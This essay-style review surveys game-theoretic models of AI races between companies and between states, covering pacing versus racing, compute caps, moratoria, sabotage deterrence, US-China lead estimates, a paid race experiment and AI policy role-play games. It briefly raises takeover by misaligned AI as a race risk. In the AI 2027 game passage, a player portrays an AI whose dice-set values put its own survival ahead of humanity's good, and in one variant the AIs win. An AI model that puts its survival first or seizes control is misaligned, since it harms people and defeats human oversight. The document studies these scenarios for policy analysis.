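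Under Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, firms that can see each other's capability without delay can sustain pacing whenever it is worth at least as much to them as racing. This also weakens the standard account, in which companies all want restraint but cannot keep to it. In the middle range, a simple threat is enough to sustain pacing. Each firm paces until the other starts racing, and then both race permanently. The firm that starts racing first gets no head start, since its rival responds immediately.

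### Hidden progress and a late start

AI companies can't immediately see each other's capability, because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability is invisible to the rival and has no effect on profit or danger. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out.

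Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cut-off, and can last at any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the two, a company gains by cheating once the lag exceeds a maximum. In Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, that maximum is about 22 months if the hazard is 0.15, but only about four months if it is 0.11. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to justify pacing. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report progress before release. This would help pacing last but would not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

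Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can respond to what they see, which gives each a reason to keep its side of the bargain. It mostly hurts in Armstrong's model, where teams choose their safety level once and can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up.

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished two months earlier, suggests that the effects of openness are less straightforward. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and danger comes only from developing new capability, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops, both race for ever in every equilibrium, again with certain disaster. But at intermediate levels of trust, learning somewhat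 faster can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

The two models also differ over what a pause achieves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, AI systems whose capability is already ahead of safety stay dangerous until safety catches up. If safety closes the gap at a rate of g per year, a gap of D takes D/g years to close. Two equal firms would rather wait than race only if D is no larger than a certain limit.

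With the same profit figures and a hazard of 0.25, that distance is about one year of full-speed development when g = 0.5, and the firms would wait about two years for safety to catch up. When g = 0.05, the distance is about 15 days of development, and the wait is about ten months. Firms that have gone any further prefer to race. So when safeguards progress slowly, companies that overshoot even slightly may find it unprofitable to wait, although they would have paced if they had stopped in time. This matters for loss of control because nobody can confirm that today's models are still within safe limits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms cannot reduce their capability, for example by withdrawing a model or removing an ability from it.

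### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker result. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and concerns two rivals close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the argument would apply equally to two companies.

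The rival that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other side gets a share S. Otherwise each side suffers a loss D. The payoffs to leading and following are

$$\text{Lead}=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Follow}=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player subtracts one from the other:

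$$\text{Lead}-\text{Follow}=(1-2S)\pi V-I$$

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the system is safe with probability 0.5, and the winner takes everything. If a disaster costs each side 200, the leader can expect to lose 60 and the follower 100, so both want to lead. If a disaster costs 2,000, the expected losses are 960 and 1,000, so leading is still better by 40.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which a player deploys at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 20 to 220 when a disaster costs 200, and from 20 to 2,020 when one costs 2,000. A bigger disaster doesn't make the players more cautious, so it only widens the region. By the same logic, Tan expects a smaller AI disaster to change little unless it leads governments to change the rules.

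Worse safeguards make the leader less likely to win the prize, so a player has less reason to go first. But with these numbers, a player would prefer to follow only if the chance of a safe system fell below 10%.

A player that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, equal to D, the harm from a disaster, times the difference in their chances of safety. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.4 and D is 2,000, this adds 200 to the advantage of leading. The players most worried about disaster then race hardest. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all said their companies would handle the technology better than the alternatives.

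In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard promotes restraint, while in Tan's, a larger disaster has no effect on restraint or reduces it. The results conflict mainly because Tan's model has no outcome in which both sides hold back, not because the hazard and the cost of a disaster are different quantities. If the follower stays out, the rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

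Suppose instead that both sides get 0 if they both hold back, and that a player who waits expects the rival to deploy with probability p. If a disaster means a loss of 200, waiting has an expected payoff of −100p and deploying has one of −60, so the player waits if p is below 0.6. If the loss is 2,000, that threshold rises to 0.96, so the larger disaster does promote restraint. Tan's cancellation occurs only if each side is certain, or very nearly certain, that the other will deploy.

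A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model is in a similar position when its rival never slows. Its best response is then to race until the hazard passes the upper cut-off, which is two and a half times the lower one in the example with g = 0.5.

Two other assumptions widen the gap. The loser in Tan's model gets almost nothing, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can fall behind and still make money. Tan also treats deployment as a single irreversible step and compares leading with following at one moment. More research time makes safety more likely in the model, but the comparison leaves out what a player could gain by using that time, which Tan leaves for later work.

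Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit today's market better than Tan's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models, and none has put the others out of business by being briefly ahead. Tan's model describes a final step at which one developer gains permanent dominance. If recursive self-improvement makes that possible, companies may behave as Fudenberg and Koh predict for years and then as Tan predicts at the end.

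Tan's remedies would be hard to apply to a risk that lacks safeguards. Under a prize-sharing agreement, in the example with a disaster costing 200, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize to keep the winner from deploying too early. Another remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the cost of the disaster to each side, and concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The deposit also requires someone who can certify a system as safe, which nobody yet knows how to do for misalignment.

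### Compute limits and calls for regulation

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a compute limit can make a race less safe, even though it slows every company. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster.

When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda gives an explanation similar to Tan's, that a firm suffers the disaster whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

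Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on danger depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, they put some of the extra resources into safety, and the danger can fall. Above a critical number of firms, the danger rises. A compute limit therefore delays AGI in either case, but when there are few firms it may make the eventual system more dangerous.

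That argument against a compute limit assumes that a company can buy safety. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, extra resources will add little safety, and the argument weakens. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) supports this with a model in which cheaper compute makes systems less safe if the effort needed to make them safe grows fast enough as they become more capable. The case for compute limits therefore looks strongest for the risks that are hardest to guard against.

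Both models support having a strong leader in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce very high safety, because that developer can afford to stay ahead and be careful. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But having fewer firms may not be safer. A year before co-writing the Chicago paper, Polborn found the reverse in a different model (*Competitively irresponsible*, 2025). In that model, the danger begins as soon as there are two competitors, the most reckless one determines how much risk everyone takes, and adding more competitors reduces that risk.

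The Chicago model could also explain why companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A company that would lose by slowing down alone may gain from a rule that slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita says that calls for industry-wide rules therefore need not be public-spirited. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such a rule could move companies from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. Critics suspect that established companies want rules that keep out newcomers. Either motive would lead companies to ask for regulation, so their requests don't show which explanation is right.

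Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Tan about unilateral restraint. If one company can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. If the company can drop it when a rival pulls ahead, that rival has little reason to slow down.

### What the models cannot settle

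Nobody has measured the quantities that determine these results. An economist might estimate α and β from companies' revenues, but estimating g requires a common scale for safety and capability, and none exists. The hazard can only be guessed. The figures of 0.10 and 0.19 show the direction of the effect of slow safeguard progress, but a real company can't use them to determine whether it is above or below the threshold.

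Unlike real companies, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on how large the hazard is. A company that estimates it at 0.05 would race in either version of the example. Better evidence of danger might therefore do more to restrain companies than a better agreement would, at least until the most optimistic company is convinced.

Another weakness of the model is its assumption that safety progresses at a fixed rate, g, even during a pause. A cap that held back AI-assisted safety research would lower g, so the hazard would have to be higher for restraint to be worthwhile. If a pause freed researchers and compute for safety work, g would rise and restraint would become easier. The dispute over whether companies could use the time gained by a cap is largely about the value of g.

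Capability is also a single quantity in all these models, so they cannot represent a company that removes its AI's virology capabilities and keeps the rest. They apply to broad caps, the kind that would be needed to guard against loss of control. Most of them treat companies and states as interchangeable, although a state may fear its rivals for reasons unrelated to profit.

If the hazard lies between Fudenberg and Koh's two cut-offs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so even knowing every number in the model would not determine which one occurs. Experiments with people can show which equilibrium players tend to reach and whether talking to each other changes that.

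## Formal models and arguments about races between states

In the United States, opponents of a national cap point to China. They argue that a country must not limit its AI systems while a dangerous rival keeps developing its own, even if nobody knows how to make such systems safe.

### The case for being first

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but first sets out the case for it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and could do most human work, including scientific research. The first country to control it would pull ahead in wealth, then in weapons, and eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other state. A country that capped its own models might let a rival gain that advantage. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the argument, because a lead of a few months could grow too fast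 for anyone to close.

People who make this case usually add that the rival is authoritarian. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI reportedly influenced Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down.

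The last part of the case concerns safety. A cap at home doesn't prevent a disaster if the rival builds a dangerous system anyway. Researchers also learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying the most advanced models, and they can use those models to help with the research, so the leading country is best placed to solve the problem. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to companies. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

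*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down, but only by the amount of their lead. Beyond that point, Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies had avoided and, if they survived, could dominate democracies militarily.

### How much risk states accept to avoid losing

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models how much danger two states will accept to beat each other. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the technology now or wait until it knows more. At level 2, it can choose between a powerful version that it barely understands and a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher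 risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. At level 3, the technology is safe.

Winning is worth 0, a disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs *e*, the enmity between them, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two states are tied at level 2. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects a loss of *e*/2. If one deploys the weaker version instead, let *p* be the chance that this ends the race, including a chance δ that it ends in disaster. Deploying saves the state *pe*/2 on average and costs it δ, so it deploys if

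$$\frac{pe}{2}>\delta$$

In this model, more enmity between states never makes the race safer. When *p* is 0.5, friendly states with an enmity of 0.04 would accept a 1% chance of disaster, while bitter enemies with an enmity of 0.8 would accept a 20% chance.

Relative knowledge has a less consistent effect. A state that is far behind gives up, which keeps the risk low. A state that is only somewhat behind can be more dangerous than an equal, but only when enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of working. Its best chance of winning is then to deploy something it doesn't understand, and the leader may deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Under those conditions, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up. Without those conditions, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as the gap closes.

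When states trade safety against performance, research that makes AI safer could make a disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version at once if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20%, the leader can too. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. Cutting the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy and raise the overall chance of a disaster. A government might be tempted to deploy a system with partly effective safeguards even if it would not deploy one with none.

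States in this model have a good reason to wait because the technology eventually becomes safe. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which it never does, which weakened the incentive to wait but left the effects of enmity and relative position much the same.

### When a moratorium serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a loss of control would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing to superintelligence. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

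Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has an 85% chance of keeping control of its system, and one that wins after pausing has a 100% chance. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both states *C*, which can be larger than the prize. If *P* is a state's chance of winning, *s* its own safety level and *s′* its rival's, its expected payoff is

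$$P\,[s-(1-s)C]+(1-P)\,[s'(1-W)-(1-s')C]$$

A pausing state can still win, but racing improves the odds. The size of the improvement depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. For two equally capable states with σ = 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the formula gives these payoffs to a state:

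| State's choice and its rival's | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. When *C* is 3, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses (0.50 against 0.33) and to race if the other races (−0.03 against −0.19). When *C* is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

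Roussel and colleagues derive general conditions for the switch. Let *P* now be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the safety level of a racing state. If its rival pauses, a state should pause when

$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,\bigl(1-\exp(-B)\bigr)(1-P)-1$$

If its rival races, it should still pause when

$$C\ge\frac{sW}{1-s}\,\bigl(\exp(B)-1\bigr)(1-P)-1$$

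In the example, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A state would join a mutual pause only if it considered a loss of control at least 2.6 or so times as bad as losing the race, with both outcomes compared to winning. It would pause alone only if it considered a loss of control about ten times as bad. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1, doubling σ reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

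In an unequal race, the leader can pause while the laggard races, which is the outcome feared by advocates of racing. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, this happens for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, and it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

When a safeguard is missing, the most important assumption is that pausing makes a state perfectly safe. This assumption fits safeguards that exist but take time to apply. If instead nobody knows how to build them, a state that pauses builds nothing, and both states get 0 if both pause. A lone racer then expects a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so a mutual pause holds only if *C* is at least 5.7. If the rival races, a state faces the same 15% chance of disaster whether or not it joins in. The risk of disaster therefore cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model, and the state races however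 large *C* is.

Without safeguards, though, the chance of disaster is probably higher than 15%. If it is 50%, a mutual pause holds once *C* reaches 1. Missing safeguards can therefore make a joint pause more attractive without giving a state a reason to pause alone. A state has such a reason only if two racing states are more likely to cause a disaster than one, because dropping out then reduces the danger.

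Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see a loss of control as costly, and cite expert statements, polls and government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows rising concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

### Whether racing is in a country's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of the premises of the case for racing but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

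| | Case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some analyses assign a lower value to a mutual race because it increases several risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and preventive war. Aligning the AI would remove only the first. A race could also upset nuclear deterrence, for example if AI made it easy to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

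A small lead in AI may not be decisive, which lowers the value of racing alone. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI, but not one that is only slightly behind. The trailing country could also steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. Bauschard adds that producing drones takes minerals, factories and energy as well as an AI model, and that a country could lead in one of these areas and trail in another.

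After both changes, racing is still never worse than holding back. The last column is the only one in which a country does better by holding back when the other does too. There, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that countries can cooperate to reduce the risks, which advocates of racing deny.

The zeros in the bottom row are also questionable. If a lead is less decisive than people think, falling behind should hurt less, and a value above 1 would make it sensible to hold back even against a racing rival. But a country that holds back would still suffer any disaster its rival caused. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. The case for being first therefore still holds if nothing can influence the rival, but it is much weaker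 if the rival is reacting to what it sees.

Their argument about safety research is stronger. They concede that researchers may need frontier models, but point out that much of the research consists of finding out when a model is too dangerous to develop further. That knowledge is of little use to a country that won't stop. Racing also shortens the time available. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had a year with each generation of models get six months. They then have to do twice as much safety work per month to keep up, while competition pushes staff and computing power towards capability work.

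This is a reply to the claim that racing helps safety, but it doesn't show that a safety-minded country should fall behind, because such a country could get ahead and then use its lead to slow down.

### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith calls that "burning a lead" and supports it, along with efforts to make joint restraint possible. In his example, a country that rushes ahead alone raises the risk of human extinction from 10% to 50%. If a rival is rushing, however, the country should rush too. The risk is 60% if the rival builds superintelligence first, so rushing lowers the risk and gives the country a better future if humanity survives.

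If the rival holds back, the answer depends on how bad a future led by the rival would be. Let a future led by your own country be worth 1, one led by the rival *v*, and extinction 0, and suppose that mutual restraint leads to a future worth halfway between 1 and *v*. Holding back is then better if

$$0.9\times\frac{1+v}{2}>0.5$$

This is true if *v* is above about 0.11, so a government would prefer rushing only if it valued a rival-led future at less than about a ninth of its own. If safeguards improve slowly and mutual restraint lowers the risk only to 40%, the 0.9 becomes 0.6, and holding back is better only if *v* is above 0.67. When extra time adds little safety, even a moderate dislike of a rival-led future can justify rushing.

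Carlsmith warns that some governments may not believe in the danger. They would rush ahead regardless of what others did, and wouldn't want an agreement. Among governments that do believe in it, he thinks joint restraint for a few years is achievable and worth serious effort, but he doubts it could last for decades.

One of Carlsmith's main worries is how a cap between rival countries would end. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence that its next model is safe, keep the details secret and let the company proceed. An international body would employ people from rival countries, who might pass those details to their own governments, so the leading country could lose its lead by asking for permission to continue. Governments could avoid this problem by banning further development, but Carlsmith thinks they are less likely to accept a cap that has no provision for lifting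 it.

He also fears that enforcing restraint worldwide could concentrate too much power in one country or coalition. He rejects the view that AI safety advocates should give up technical research and work only for a ban. That research would eventually allow a cap to end.

### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain each other without an agreement, through what is called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project, first covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and criticise the proposal.

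The threat of sabotage has to do more than stop the project. In the first column of the table above, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If sabotage succeeded half the time and returned both countries to mutual restraint, trying to race would still be worth 3.5 on average. The threat would deter the attempt only if a failed project left the country more than 1 point worse off than not trying, or if sabotage succeeded much more often.

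Sabotage could become harder as AI helps developers fix security flaws and guard their data centres. If missile strikes were the only method that still worked, a state would have to choose between letting its rival win and starting a war, perhaps acting on mistaken intelligence about what a data centre was training. Carlsmith considers the arrangement dangerously unstable for similar reasons, though he notes that it could arise without much negotiation. He suggests that countries with an agreement might deliberately build data centres where rivals could strike them if the agreement collapsed.

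Like compute limits, deterrence would also weaken as algorithms improve, and bombs do not destroy algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage threats might delay superintelligence but could not prevent it permanently. They are unsure whether such threats would make nuclear war more or less likely than an open race would.

### How long a lead lasts

Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the United States is. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. It also estimates that safety laws would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would shrink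 a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. That is a good reply to people who oppose testing rules because of China, but a cap would reduce the US advantage far more than such rules would.

America's lead also depends on policy. The Decoder reports that Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 in May 2026. In the more favourable one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, but only if the US government stops chip smuggling, restricts Chinese access to foreign data centres and prevents Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has established how much Chinese progress depends on such copying, but if it depends heavily, a slowdown in America would slow China as well.

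In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the estimates above, the American lead is about that long, so the United States could just about take that time alone without falling behind. If safeguards against loss of control take five years, the lead would run out first, and only a cap that also binds China would last long enough.

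The measures that protect the lead may make a joint cap harder to agree on. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It isn't clear that China is racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for this in Chinese rhetoric or investment. If that is still true, an American race could prompt China to race too.

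## Experiments and simulation games with people

Whether an American race would prompt a Chinese one depends partly on how people respond when a rival speeds up. There is little direct evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to compete in a simplified AI race. Other researchers have run role-playing games in which people act as companies and governments.

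### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. The players' average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

Each player represented a company and competed against one anonymous opponent. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever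 was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

The winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who tied each faced a risk based on their own choices, and a loser faced none.

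The table gives a player's expected points for four simple combinations of strategies, followed by how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, opponent always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always Safe, opponent always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
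| **Actual share of Unsafe choices** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe, whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the opponent, so there are two equilibria, one with both players Safe and one with both Unsafe.

In the preregistered comparison, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, although it cut the expected earnings from mutual Unsafe play by three quarters. The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the others. That difference is statistically significant in a simple test, but it is weak evidence. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in an analysis that accounts for nationality, other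 personal characteristics, and the influence of paired players on each other.

Before the race, each player also chose one of six gambles, as a measure of their willingness to take risks. Their choice of gamble did not predict whether they would choose Unsafe.

### One pair's rounds

The following pair is invented, but it follows the rules for the 60% group.

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
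|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

A has 8.4 points and leads by half a step, and B has 6.6. Suppose the race continues and round 6 turns out to be the last. Counting the prize and the risk of a setback, the players can expect these totals, with A's first:

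| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 76.6, 7.6 | 41.3, 41.3 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 66.5, 7.2 | 66.2, 8.6 |

B does better with Unsafe whatever A does, mainly because Unsafe offers B's only chance of a tie. A would prefer to play Safe if B did, but A can work out that B will choose Unsafe, so A's best reply is also Unsafe. A wins the race but has a 40% chance of losing everything, and B gets about 17p from it.

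### What predicted unsafe choices

The strongest predictor in the main analysis was the opponent's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Players may have been responding to each other, but some pairs may also have been more reckless than others throughout. The analysis the researchers planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. In that analysis, the odds increase 1.3 times for a player who had just chosen Safe, compared with 1.9 times in the main analysis, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

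Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were slightly more likely to choose it later, with about 1.3 times the odds. This link was weaker and only marginally significant once the analysis included what had happened in between.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe than players who were level. This difference was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. B's position in round 6 shows why a player who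 is behind would take more risks, but the experiment doesn't establish that such players generally do.

The researchers also built a model of how such behaviour might spread. It has 100 simulated players and four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. From time to time, a simulated player compares its strategy with another's. If the other strategy earns *d* more points, the player adopts it with probability

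$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-kd}}$$

where *k* measures how strongly players respond to earnings. Players also switch strategy at random now and then.

When *k* is 2, nearly everyone adopts the better strategy. Always Unsafe then dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, and opening with Unsafe before copying dominates at 60%. At 90%, the simulated players open with Safe and copy each other, so almost nobody chooses Unsafe, whereas real players chose it 56% of the time. The model came closest to the data when *k* was only 0.01 and players switched at random 5% of the time. At that setting, a player adopts a strategy worth 50 more points only 62% of the time. The fitted model gets the direction of the differences between groups right, but with a setting at which people barely respond to what they earn.

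### Private risk and shared disaster

In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and people who never joined the race, and a company that bears only part of the harm has less reason to be careful. Players could also escape all danger by losing, but losing wouldn't protect a company if a rival's AI killed everyone. A company that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway gains little safety by holding back, as in Tan's model. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would not gamble with other people's lives. The experiment can't show whether these differences would make companies more or less careful overall.

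As in Armstrong's race model, players could be completely safe while still moving forward, but they could not stop developing. The results are therefore more relevant to pacing than to a capability cap. The players also could not talk to each other or make an agreement.

### Playing companies and governments

Role-playing games do let players negotiate. In Intelligence Rising, one of the earlier ones, four teams usually play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Its developers found that companies generally ended up racing while telling governments how much they cared about safety. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and cooperation was a major challenge.

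According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), players who think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The game's developers say this concern has been growing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The players chose the ban and the moderator judged its consequences. A game like this can show what people do under pressure, but the dangers they face depend partly on what the designers already believe.

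The AI Futures Project runs a game based on *AI 2027*, its forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler recounts a session with about a dozen players, including one playing the US president and one representing everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A dice roll set the AI's values, which required Adler to put its survival ahead of humanity's good.

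In two variants of the game, the organisers gave one government a strong fear of AI and the competence to act on it. When that government was the United States, it led an international pause and the humans won easily, but when it was China, the AIs won easily. One session of each variant is very little evidence, and the organisers assigned the fear. Still, the outcomes suggest that a pause depends on whether the government that wants one has enough leverage over the others.

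### Officials in a crisis

The RAND Corporation has run a larger series of exercises. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine crises and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions with 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge. They usually play senior US officials who must agree on advice for the president.

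One scenario directly tests the argument about China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025; RAND uses the same main title throughout the series) summarises six sessions of it. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

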